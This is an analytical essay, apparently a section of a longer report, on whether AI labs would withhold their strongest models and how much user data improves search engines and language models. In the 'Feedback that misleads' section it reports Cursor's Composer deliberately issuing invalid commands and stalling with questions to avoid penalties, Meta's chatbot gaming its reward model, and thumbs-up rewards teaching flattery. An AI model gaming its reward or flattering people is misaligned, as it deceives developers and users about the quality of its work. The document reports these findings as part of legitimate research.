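Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed keeping models internal for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes these debates, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some have proposed reserving future frontier models for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but also that the company might hold models back even if that hurt the company. A lab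 that withheld a model for safety would have no obvious need to hide the model's existence, and might want to explain the decision.

One reply to Kokotajlo is that secrets leak. His own example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders tried hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. Soviet spies still got in, and Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. AI labs have had leaks too. Acharya and Delaney describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025.

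Leaks don't inform everyone equally, though, and they might reveal that a model exists without showing what it can do. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret AGI project even if the American public doesn't. A commenter on his essay thought that investors and people in the industry would basically know what was happening, but that others could dismiss the reports as hype unless they had more credible sources.

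Labs also have reasons to reveal their unreleased models, such as taking credit for the results. In September 2026, as Liberty recounts, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than Astra, which had just come out. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known problem in mathematics. These disclosures are evidence against complete secrecy, though a lab may have been using a model privately for some time before announcing it.

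### What manufacturers keep secret

Surveys of older industries give a rough idea of when secrecy protects an innovation well. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 American R&D managers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well different methods protect an innovation. For new production processes, secrecy averaged 4.3, above patents (3.5 for preventing copying) but below lead time, the advantage of getting there first (5.1). For new products, secrecy averaged only 3.6, the lowest of any method, while lead time averaged 5.4. Secrecy is less useful for products because competitors can buy them and take them apart, whereas a factory is harder to get into.

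The difference had largely disappeared by 1994, according to a survey of 1,478 manufacturing research units analysed in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000). Managers said that secrecy had effectively protected about 51% of their process innovations, more than any other method. They gave about the same figure for product innovations, nearly level with lead time at 53%.

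A model that helps build its successor is much like a manufacturing process, because outsiders eventually see the new model but not how the lab made it. If labs behave like these manufacturers, it would be ordinary for them to keep quiet about the systems they use for research.

The surveys are less helpful on whether a lab would refuse to sell such a system. A manufacturer can sell a new product while keeping secret how it works, just as labs sell models without publishing everything about how they trained them. So the high scores for secrecy don't measure how often companies withheld a product that customers wanted. AI is also unusual because the same model can be both the product and part of the process. A closer comparison would be a toolmaker deciding whether to sell other toolmakers its best machine, which it also uses to build the next one. Neither survey measured how often companies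 in that position decide not to sell.

### Where the two views disagree on the facts

Both sides accept that labs want revenue and that better AI speeds up research. They disagree partly about how much a lab gains from more user data. If corrections from another ten million users still improve a model substantially, a lab like the one Cotra describes will fall behind a competitor that releases its best model. Kokotajlo similarly writes that secrecy might fail if training AGI required learning from millions of customer interactions, though he doesn't expect that requirement.

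A lab would have little reason to release its best model for the data if it could get equally good data elsewhere. It might use its own employees, paid experts, simulated tasks or the customers of a weaker model. Cotra thinks these sources may be enough, while Narayanan doubts that they can replace work in real organisations as a source of data.

A lab that expects private use to put it permanently ahead might accept the lost sales that Ball described, but it would still need enough money from investors or other products to keep operating in the meantime.

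The labs' past behaviour gives some indication of which pressures have been stronger. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. Patel expects the gap to grow, but this average doesn't show whether it was growing.

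## How fast the value of more user data falls: evidence from search and retail

Much of the best evidence on what user data are worth comes from web search. A search engine records which results people click and can use those records to rank results for the next person. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) explains that antitrust authorities argue Google's store of data helps keep rivals out, while Google argues that the returns to more data are modest. The same question matters for an AI lab, because if more user data keep improving a product substantially, a lab that keeps its best model internal gives up valuable data.

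### How data can tip a market

In a data network effect, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) modeled this loop mathematically in *Competing with Big Data*. In the model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to spend on improving their products, and a firm with more data about what users want can make the next improvement more cheaply.

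Suppose one firm starts slightly ahead. It has more users, so it collects more data and each improvement costs it less. It improves faster and draws users away from its rival. Eventually the rival realises that the leader can match any improvement at a lower cost, and it stops investing. The market has "tipped", and in the model the weaker firm never recovers more than a negligible share. Hiring the leader's best engineers wouldn't save it, because the leader would still have the data.

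This result depends on quality having no upper limit. In older models of firms that learn by producing, the leader's costs fall towards a minimum. The follower's costs reach the same minimum later, and the two firms then compete on equal terms. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that something similar would happen in their model if quality had an upper limit. Tipping also stops if the firms have to share their data, since both then face the same costs.

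This theory gives an AI lab a reason to release early, while the market is still open, but much less reason once the lab has won the market. The theory also predicts that the leader cuts its spending on innovation after the market tips, because no rival threatens it. A dominant lab could therefore keep a better model internal without losing many customers.

The loop also works only if data from one user improve the product for others. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) calls this across-user learning and gives the example of Google Maps, which uses data from drivers' phones to detect slow traffic and give other drivers better routes. A Nest thermostat mostly does within-user learning. It learns when one household likes the heating on, which doesn't help other households. Within-user learning makes customers reluctant to switch, because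 a new thermostat would have to learn their habits from scratch, but it doesn't create a network effect on its own.

A chatbot can learn about each user and also learn across users. If it remembers a customer's projects and preferences, that customer has a reason to stay, but the lab learns nothing that helps anyone else. A lab can retain customers this way with any model it sells, including one weaker than its best. Only learning across users could make the lab's next model better for everyone.

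In Hagiu and Wright's main model, a firm learns from additional customers only up to a point. An early lead in data helps a firm in this model, but a newcomer with less data can still win if it will eventually get more value out of data than the incumbent. The newcomer has to charge low prices at first to attract the customers it learns from.

### Rare and popular searches

How close real products are to such a ceiling depends on the task. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. One night in April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm the same and produced search results using 12 different amounts of its past click data, from all of it down to 0.1%.

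The researchers sorted a week of German users' queries into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 queries from each. Users entered each of the most popular 0.2% of queries about 72 times that week, and each of the least popular 75% about once. People then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

For the three most popular groups of queries, Cliqz's results improved until it used about 20% of its data, and then more data made almost no difference. Its results for these queries were about as good as Google's. For the two rarest groups, which made up 74% of all searches, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data.

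A product can therefore have diminishing returns to data and still benefit greatly from more of it. If people have clicked on results for a query 1,000 times, a fifth of that data is 200 clicks, which is plenty to find the best link, but a fifth of five clicks is only one, which is too few. A search engine answers an enormous number of different queries, and it has received most of them only a few times.

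Klein and colleagues think they probably understate the value of data. Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts, and it scaled every click count down by the same proportion, whereas a real search engine with less data would also have noisier data. But Cliqz also rounded the counts down, which may exaggerate how much the rarest queries suffer from a small loss of data. A link with a single click counted as zero at the 90% level, although randomly deleting a tenth of the data would usually have kept that click.

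The experiment also couldn't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google on rare queries with enough data, because Google may have had a better algorithm for them.

The German finance ministry funded the work. Jens Prüfer, a co-author, also co-wrote the model of tipping described above and had proposed data sharing between search engines as early as 2012. Cliqz was competing with Google, and shortly after the experiment it announced that it was closing.

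### A logarithmic curve

Allcott and colleagues measured the returns to data at a much larger search engine, Microsoft's Bing. They took 43,991 queries with no record on Bing in the previous year and followed each for a year as searches accumulated. They judged quality by the click-through rate, the percentage of searches in which the user clicked on the top result.

Click-through can change for reasons unrelated to data. For example, people who search for a news event on the first day may be more eager to click than people who search for it a month later. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different link at the top.

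The estimated curve relating Bing's click-through rate to the amount of data it has is very close to logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. If Bing had 4.28 times as much data, which would put it roughly level with Google, its click-through rate would rise by 1.29 percentage points, from 23.5% to 24.8%.

These figures are enough to work out what more data are worth at different sizes. Suppose that quality, measured as the click-through rate, is

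*q*(*n*) = *a* + *b* ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of searches the company has on record, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying the data by 4.28 adds *b* × ln(4.28) to quality, whatever *n* was to begin with. Since ln(4.28) is about 1.454 and the gain is 1.29 points, *b* is 1.29 ÷ 1.454, or about 0.89. Doubling the data then adds 0.89 × ln(2), or about 0.61 points.

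Small and large companies gain the same amount from doubling their searches, but a large company needs far more additional searches to double. The table applies the formula to three invented companies.

| Searches on record | Searches needed to double | Gain from doubling | Gain from one million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.61 points | 0.61 points |
| 100 million | 100 million | 0.61 points | 0.009 points |
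| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.61 points | 0.00009 points |

A million extra searches are worth about 7,000 times as much to the smallest company as to the largest, but more data always help the largest too. If it always has 4.28 times as much data as a rival, it will always be 1.29 points ahead. A logarithmic curve therefore falls between the two theories. It has no ceiling that would let the follower catch up, but the leader can widen the gap only by increasing the *ratio* of its data to its rival's.

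Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They measured only new queries, few of which ever become popular, and extrapolated the curve to popular ones. On a logarithmic curve, 4.28 times as much data improves results for popular queries as much as for rare ones. If results for popular queries stop improving, as they seemed to at Cliqz, the curve overstates what Google's data would add. But results at Cliqz may have been improving too slowly for the raters to notice, because a seven-point rating scale might miss an improvement of half a percentage point in clicks.

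Adding 1,000 searches to Bing's data for every query, rather than multiplying the data it has, would raise click-through by 1.55 percentage points, more than matching Google's data volume would. Most of that gain would come from rare queries, because 1,000 more searches is a hundredfold increase for a query with ten searches but only a 0.1% increase for one with a million. A company's gain from more users therefore depends heavily on whether they provide kinds of data it has little of.

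Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research group funded by Microsoft. These ties don't all favor the same finding, because Microsoft would benefit from evidence that Google's data are valuable and Google from evidence that they aren't.

### Losing access to a leader's data

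A company with little data can sometimes benefit from another company's data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a large Chinese technology company that was building its own search product. When users began to type a query, the company's app suggested ways to complete it. The company paid the country's leading search engine for some of these suggestions and mixed them with its own.

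For 108 days in 2021, the company stopped showing the leader's suggestions to about half of more than 2.3 million users, chosen at random. These users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others, so a click-through rate of 10% would have fallen to about 9.5%.

The loss shrank from about 8–9% in the first three weeks to 3.6–4.5% in the last three or four. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved as it collected more data from users who now saw only those. The loss was smaller for queries that people had already searched for more often, which supports this explanation. It also shrank among new users, which suggests that users hadn't merely got used to worse suggestions. Each half of the experiment learned only from its own users, so improvements in one half couldn't affect the other.

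The leader's suggestions therefore helped the company at first but also slowed its own data collection. Distillation is similar in that a stronger model's outputs can replace some user data, at least for a while. In this trial, however, the suggestions went straight to users, and the company did not train on them.

Lei and colleagues could not tell how much of the 4.6% came from the leader's data and how much from its algorithm, because the company received only finished suggestions. They also studied just one company and one stage of its system. Chinese public research funds paid for the work.

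Their results seem to conflict with Klein and colleagues' on one point. The leader's suggestions helped most in popular categories of content, whereas more data helped Cliqz most with rare queries. Part of the explanation may be that a popular category, such as sport, contains many rare queries. The companies were also at different stages. Cliqz already had enough data on popular queries, while the Chinese company was new to search and had much to learn even about common topics. The leader could also show it what many people were searching for at that moment, which is most useful for popular subjects.

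### When more data make other data more useful

Using Yahoo search records, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that a search engine learns faster from many users when it also knows more about each one. The count *n* used so far can therefore be misleading, because it treats all searches as equally informative.

Suppose some people who search for "jaguar" want the car and others want the animal. A search engine that has no data on these users can't separate their clicks by interest, so it can only put the more popular meaning first. If it has data showing which of them often read about cars, it can use the same clicks to work out which link suits each group. In their 2020 discussion paper *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi conclude that a search engine with longer user histories may therefore improve faster than an equally efficient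 rival with just as many users.

This can hide or even reverse diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* in the formula *b* ln(*n*) is 0.5 and a query has 1,000 searches. Doubling the searches adds about 0.35 points. If the company has also collected longer histories of its users, and these raise *b* to 0.6, the two changes together add about 1.1 points, three times as much. Returns could therefore fall for each kind of data and still rise for a company that gathers both.

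An earlier abstract of *Complementarities in Learning from Data* described evidence "consistent with locally increasing returns to scale", meaning that over some range each extra unit of data adds more than the one before. The published abstract omits this phrase and makes a more modest point, that ignoring the interaction might lead people to underestimate the advantage of having more data. Sapi works at the European Commission, which has brought antitrust cases against Google.

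In one retail case, one kind of data improves forecasts and another hardly does. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) uses Amazon's private sales records to study how well the company forecasts demand. Amazon can gain data by selling a product for longer or by selling more products. Statistical theory suggests that the forecast error should shrink in proportion to 1/√*N* + 1/√*T*, where *N* is the number of products and *T* is the number of periods a product has been on sale. To halve the part of the error that depends on *T*, Amazon would need a sales history four times as long.

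Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to a category had almost no effect. In the 2018 working paper, Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts had become more accurate over time after they allowed for both kinds of data. This suggests that the improvement came partly from better models and technology, which a company can develop without more customers.

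These studies make it hard to assign a single value to more data. A new customer buying a familiar product, a new product, and another year of records from an existing customer all enlarge the database, but they may improve the service by very different amounts.

### Better results, same market share

Klein and colleagues conclude that Google should have to share its data, because small search engines can't compete without it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that sharing would have little effect. The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, more data improved search results, and the potential gain was largest for rare queries.

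One difference is the size of the search engine. Cliqz was small and had seen many queries only about once a week, so more data still helped it a lot, while Bing already had a large store of data. Allcott and colleagues also report an average over all searches, which makes the gain look small. Even so, the 1.29-point gain is about 5.5% of Bing's starting rate of 23.5%. This is similar to the 4.6% gain that Lei and colleagues measured for a different product, search suggestions.

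The bigger difference is that Klein and colleagues mainly measured the quality of results, while Allcott and colleagues also estimated how many people would switch search engines if quality changed. In Allcott and colleagues' model, giving Google's data to Bing left Google's share of the American desktop search market unchanged at 88.9%.

This estimate comes from an experiment with 2,354 internet users. Some participants who normally used Google accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These people noticed that the results were worse, but their use of Bing fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could have been as large as nine points. Many people also stayed with their existing search engine because they had never tried the other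 one. Of those paid to switch to Bing, a third chose to keep it afterward.

A data network effect requires that more data improve the product, that a better product attract more users, and that those users supply more data. At Bing, extra data would improve the results a little, but better results would attract few new users, so the effect would be weak. Similarly, Lei and colleagues found that people who got worse suggestions clicked on fewer of them but didn't search any less.

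Klein and colleagues suggest that Bing's adoption of ChatGPT in 2023 tested whether a better algorithm could overcome a shortage of data. Google's share stayed at around 90%, but this is weak evidence that data matter more, because market share is a poor guide to what data contribute. If most people never try Bing, they won't notice when it gets better, whether the cause is more data or a better algorithm.

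### From search engines to general AI models

The distinction between rare and common cases probably also applies to general AI models. A model that has handled millions of requests to summarise an email will learn little from another million. It could learn much more from rare failures, like the odd ticket in the earlier booking example. Narayanan's argument that labs must learn from deployment is strongest for these cases.

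The size of the gains in search is a much weaker guide. A 1.29-point increase in clicks makes little difference to someone who can try the next link. The same increase would matter far more for the booking agent, which has to get 20 steps right in a row. Adding 1.29 points to its 98% success rate at each step would raise the share of trips it books correctly from about 67% to about 87%. A lab might therefore pay a lot for data that bring a small gain in reliability.

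Customers may also respond more strongly to quality in AI than in search. Programmers switch coding products easily, as Altman pointed out, and companies that spend large sums on AI have good reason to compare suppliers, while most people who use a free search engine don't compare alternatives. Quality could therefore affect a lab's number of users much more than it affected Bing's, and better data could bring the lab more customers.

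Search engines learn little about one query from another. Allcott and colleagues tested this with the 50 queries most closely related to each one they studied. Only nearly identical queries helped much, and few queries had such close matches. Allowing for this learning raised the benefit of having as much data as Google only from 1.29 to 1.49 points. Amazon likewise gained almost nothing from selling more products in the same category. A general AI model uses the same weights for every task, so a correction to one program might help it write many others. This could make each record more valuable than a click, but it could also make customers easier to replace, because a lab could learn the same lesson from its staff or from another product.

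Labs also have sources of data that search engines lack. A lab can check whether a program works by running it, while a search engine needs users to show which links they prefer. Evidence from language models is a better guide than evidence from search or retail to how far such sources can replace users.

Finally, the search studies measured a product that stayed much the same while its data changed. Cliqz, for example, froze its algorithm. Labs, however, replace their models every few months, and, as in the Alder example, corrections to an old model may be of little use to a new one. Only part of the data a lab has collected may therefore still be useful.

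This affects how much a lab loses by delaying a release. Suppose a lab has collected users' records at a steady rate for three years, and then keeps its new model internal for six months. If it collected nothing in that time, it would have three years of records instead of three and a half. On a logarithmic curve, the missing records would have added about a fifth as much as doubling the data, or 0.14 points on Bing's scale. In practice the lab would lose less, because customers would keep using the previous model.

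But suppose the new model can run a company's payroll for a month without help, and the old one can't. Customers will not give the old model that job, so the lab has no records of how such work goes wrong. Here *n* is close to zero, and the lab could learn a great deal from the first few thousand attempts. The data a lab gives up by withholding a model are therefore most valuable when the model can do something new that the lab can't try out on its own work.

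## What users' data add to language models, and what can replace them

A search engine can use a click almost unprocessed, because the click shows which link a person chose, but a lab has to do much more with a conversation before using it to train a language model. Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company did this work for chat models that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

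### From a conversation to a training signal

The cycle starts when Meta releases a model and logs people's conversations with it. Filters remove private and unsafe material. Millions of conversations remain, far more than Meta can use, so it discards near-duplicates and balances the rest, for example by limiting each character to 3% of the data.

Next, someone has to judge the answers. Paid annotators read a conversation with two possible replies, choose the more engaging one, and sometimes rewrite a bad one. Meta uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score. It adjusts the scores to fit the formula

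P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer A. Once the scores predict annotators' choices well enough, Meta can use the reward model to grade replies that nobody has read.

Meta then updates the chat model. For each message in the data, it generates several replies and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest score. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and small changes to the weights make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers check the result on test questions, then run an A/B test in which about 10% of users, chosen at random, get the new version for a week while another 10% keep the old one. If the new version does better, Meta releases it and uses its conversations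 to start the next cycle.

A company can skip the annotators if it can score users' actions directly. Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

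0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The model learns from experience to show nothing otherwise. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor needs only about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next.

### What Meta and Cursor gained

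Meta built 15 versions of its model, seven before the product's public launch in July 2024 and eight after. Seven of the eight later versions beat the model they were meant to replace. Meta measured breadth, roughly how often people came back during the test week, and depth, how much they used the product if they used it at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Users' data can explain only part of the improvement. Some came from new features, such as pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%. Annotators' choices supplied the main reward, because Nie and colleagues found that users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

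Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same time, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The new model was therefore much better at holding back bad suggestions, but it gave users about as many useful ones as before.

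Cursor later built a similar loop for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, so if 80 of every 100 edits had survived before, about 82 would afterwards. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor can run several cycles a day, so small gains may add up.

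All of these figures come from companies describing their own products. They measure how well a model suits one product's users, which is different from its general ability. People may chat longer with a model that flatters them, and programmers may accept more suggestions from a model that attempts only easy edits.

Meta's model got worse at other work. Its seventh version scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta started from, and 66.6% on a set of programming problems, compared with 86.0%. Meta finished this version before the public launch, so data from the launch didn't cause the decline. Training the model to be engaging probably did, whoever supplied the data. A lab that wants a model to do AI research would gain little from making it more engaging, but it could gain more from a product like Composer, whose users do similar work.

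### Feedback that misleads

A user's reaction can be a poor guide to an answer's quality. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying thank you or good night, so a model rewarded for thumbs-up learns to flatter. People also rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer. Meta therefore used predicted reactions to help choose training examples, but not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

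Meta had trouble even with its main reward. On conversations from the public, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but on conversations from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta gave this version to users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly instead of replies that people liked. Since then Meta has treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

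Composer also found loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues think real users make such tricks easier to catch, because a customer who needs working code will complain, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Wide release may therefore help developers check a reward even when it adds little to the training data.

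Customers can catch a failure only if they can see it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work for simulated customers by day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one test, the customers could read the agent's messages but couldn't see the database the agent was supposed to change. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The same problem applies to large models and real people, though the exact figure may not. For example, someone who asks an agent to file a tax return may be happy with the work until the tax office finds an error.

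### Data from the newest model

A lab that already sells an older model has plenty of user data, so if it withholds a new model, it loses only what the new model's users would have added. The size of that loss depends largely on the value of on-policy data, which is data produced by the model the lab is training.

The mathematics of Tab's training shows why such data matter. To raise the average reward, *J*, Cursor changes the model's weights, *θ*, in the direction

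∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R* ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)].

Here *s* is the code on the user's screen, *a* is a suggestion, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and *R* is the reward. For each suggestion, the program works out which change to the weights would make it more likely, then moves the weights in that direction if the user accepted the suggestion and in the opposite direction if the user rejected it. E is the average over suggestions made by the current model. Once the weights change, the old suggestions come from a slightly different model and their average is no longer right, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

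Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with its newest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions, and compared them on real users. The first copy did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. This experiment comes close to measuring what a lab loses by withholding its newest model, at least for a social chatbot.

Data on annotators' choices also went out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 51.3% of annotators' choices in a batch of live chats from that December, barely better than chance. A reward model whose training data included data from December predicted 66.9%.

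Old conversations still have some value, however. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained newer models on 14,000 conversations that people had held with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their method uses the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model being trained reads the conversation twice, once without the complaint and once with it, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the original answer. The training signal for a word is

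ln(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it).

If the probability of a needless word falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely.

After this training, a judge preferred 51.9% of the answers that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave on a standard test, up from 49.3%. Its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. A smaller model improved more on the first test but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. The gains are modest, but they came from conversations with older models built by a different company.

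Developers can also collect on-policy data without the public. The new model has to make the attempts, but a program, a paid expert or an employee can judge them. In Meta's comparison, users supplied only the conversations leading up to each reply. The model in training wrote new replies, and the reward model scored them.

Meta even used the same process to improve models with 405 billion weights that it didn't release. To save computing power, it offered the public only a model with 70 billion weights, which it trained partly on replies written by the larger ones. Alder, the invented lab, similarly sold a distilled model and kept the stronger one for itself.

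### Tasks a lab can check for itself

Most labs don't depend on a fast feedback loop like Cursor's. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers usually improve a model by collecting human annotations or building simulated environments with checkable results. After release, the model typically learns nothing from the tasks it is used for.

Programming suits this approach well. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, on more code and then used reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. The agent gets a problem and a codebase, makes several attempts, and receives a reward for code that is correct and concise. All these attempts are on-policy or nearly so, and no customer has to see them.

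Cursor still needed to know how customers use its product. It chose training problems to match the most common uses, and it found that scores on public tests are only loosely related to how useful a model is in practice. Its own test uses tasks from its engineers' working sessions. The task descriptions are shorter than those in public tests, with a median of 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. A company can therefore use knowledge of its customers to build better simulations even if it never trains on their data. A lab can get much of that knowledge from people who use its older models.

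Jackson and colleagues write that simulation has worked very well for coding, and that Composer's training relies mainly on it. They added the loop with live users because a simulation can reproduce a computer almost exactly, but not a person. It is easier for a program to test whether code runs than to predict that a tired programmer will misread a question or change the request halfway through.

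Computer use is a harder test of simulation, because an agent has to navigate many different programs. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with instructional videos from sites such as YouTube. They used a language model to cut the videos into tasks, break the tasks into small reusable operations, and combine the operations into new tasks with automatic checks. An agent then attempted the tasks on virtual computers. When it made a mistake, the system returned it to the last good point with a hint about what went wrong. Yu and colleagues trained the agent on about 115,000 tasks by imitation and then on about 12,000 by reinforcement learning.

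The table compares the agent with its starting model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and with Claude Opus 5, which did best of all the models tested. Scores are out of 100. On Agents' Last Exam, a task counts only if the agent completes it fully.

| Test | Starting model | After training | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld Verified (shorter tasks) | 54.6 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (longer tasks) | 0.8 | 36.9 | 64.2 |
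| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | 13.5 | 43.9 | 55.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam (screen and command line) | 1.3 | 25.0 | 28.3 |

These are large improvements for an agent that learned without customers. But when Yu and colleagues had the model label and check the data for its own next round of training, it improved much less than when a stronger model did so. Synthetic data worked best here when it added something the agent lacked, such as real workflows from the videos or a stronger model's labels and checks.

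This seriously limits a lab's strongest model, since the lab has no better model to teach it. The lab could use its strongest model to produce excellent training data for a cheaper product but still lack an equally good way to improve the model itself. To improve it as effectively, the lab would need checks that don't depend on the model's own judgement, such as running code or measuring the result of an experiment.

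### Experts and employees

Where a program can't check an answer, a lab can pay people to do it. Meta's model improved a great deal this way before its public launch. Between the second and seventh versions, the rate at which it broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 7.5%. With the eighth version, the first after launch, the rate fell only to 5.8%. Meta had tried some early versions on small groups of outside users, but it relied mainly on annotators and internal testers.

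Experts hired to produce data cost money, know only their own fields, and have less at stake than someone who needs the task done. For example, an annotator who plans an imaginary wedding won't find out if the agent booked the wrong church.

Employees do real work, and an experiment at Tencent shows how much a company can learn from it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on edits by developers at Tencent Cloud. When the model suggested code, the system recorded the place in the file, waited until the developer moved on, and treated the code then in that place as the right answer. Another language model cut this code down to the part the developer had needed first, and further filters removed errors and private information. The completion model learned to produce the corrected code directly.

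Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their code that the model wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model hadn't simply learned to make fewer suggestions. Dong and colleagues then tested whether the method also helped users outside the company. These users accepted 25.0% of suggestions from the ordinary model and 37.6% from the one trained on employees' edits, so in this case employees' data was a very good substitute for customers' data.

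A large lab could collect this much data from its own employees. More than 10,000 developers made an average of 273 requests each per day, or about 2.7 million in total, but the main training set contained only 50,000 filtered examples. At the same rate, 5,000 employees would make nearly 1.4 million requests a day. More data would still help, as it does for rare searches. In a separate test on Python code, Dong and colleagues found no plateau between 30,000 and 200,000 examples.

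They conclude that companies need wide deployment to encounter unusual cases, and that the resulting data will protect a leader from its competitors. Their experiment only partly supports this. It shows that corrections are valuable, but those corrections came from inside the company. Tencent's developers also do much the same work as outside users, whereas a lab has few employees who run a hospital ward or settle insurance claims. For programming and AI research, a lab's own staff may be among the best people to learn from.

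Meta has also tried to train AI agents on its staff's office work. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, the company installed software that recorded mouse movements, clicks and typing in work programs, with occasional screenshots, hoping to teach agents to use menus and keyboard shortcuts. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta paused the programme in June 2026 because staff throughout the company had been able to see sensitive data from it. An employer can collect this kind of data without releasing a model, but it has to protect its staff's privacy, and recordings of clicks may be much less useful than corrections to a model's mistakes.

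### The customers who pay most

Even a widely released model may bring a lab less training data than its sales suggest. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses and developers who use its API. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, quotes this clause from them: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." The version with this clause took effect in June 2025, and Anthropic (2024) used the same words in earlier terms for customers who bought access through Google's cloud.

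Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business can opt in to letting Anthropic train on the data it submits by joining a Development Partner Program. For consumer chats, training is on unless the user turns it off, according to Terms.Law, a website that compares AI companies' terms.

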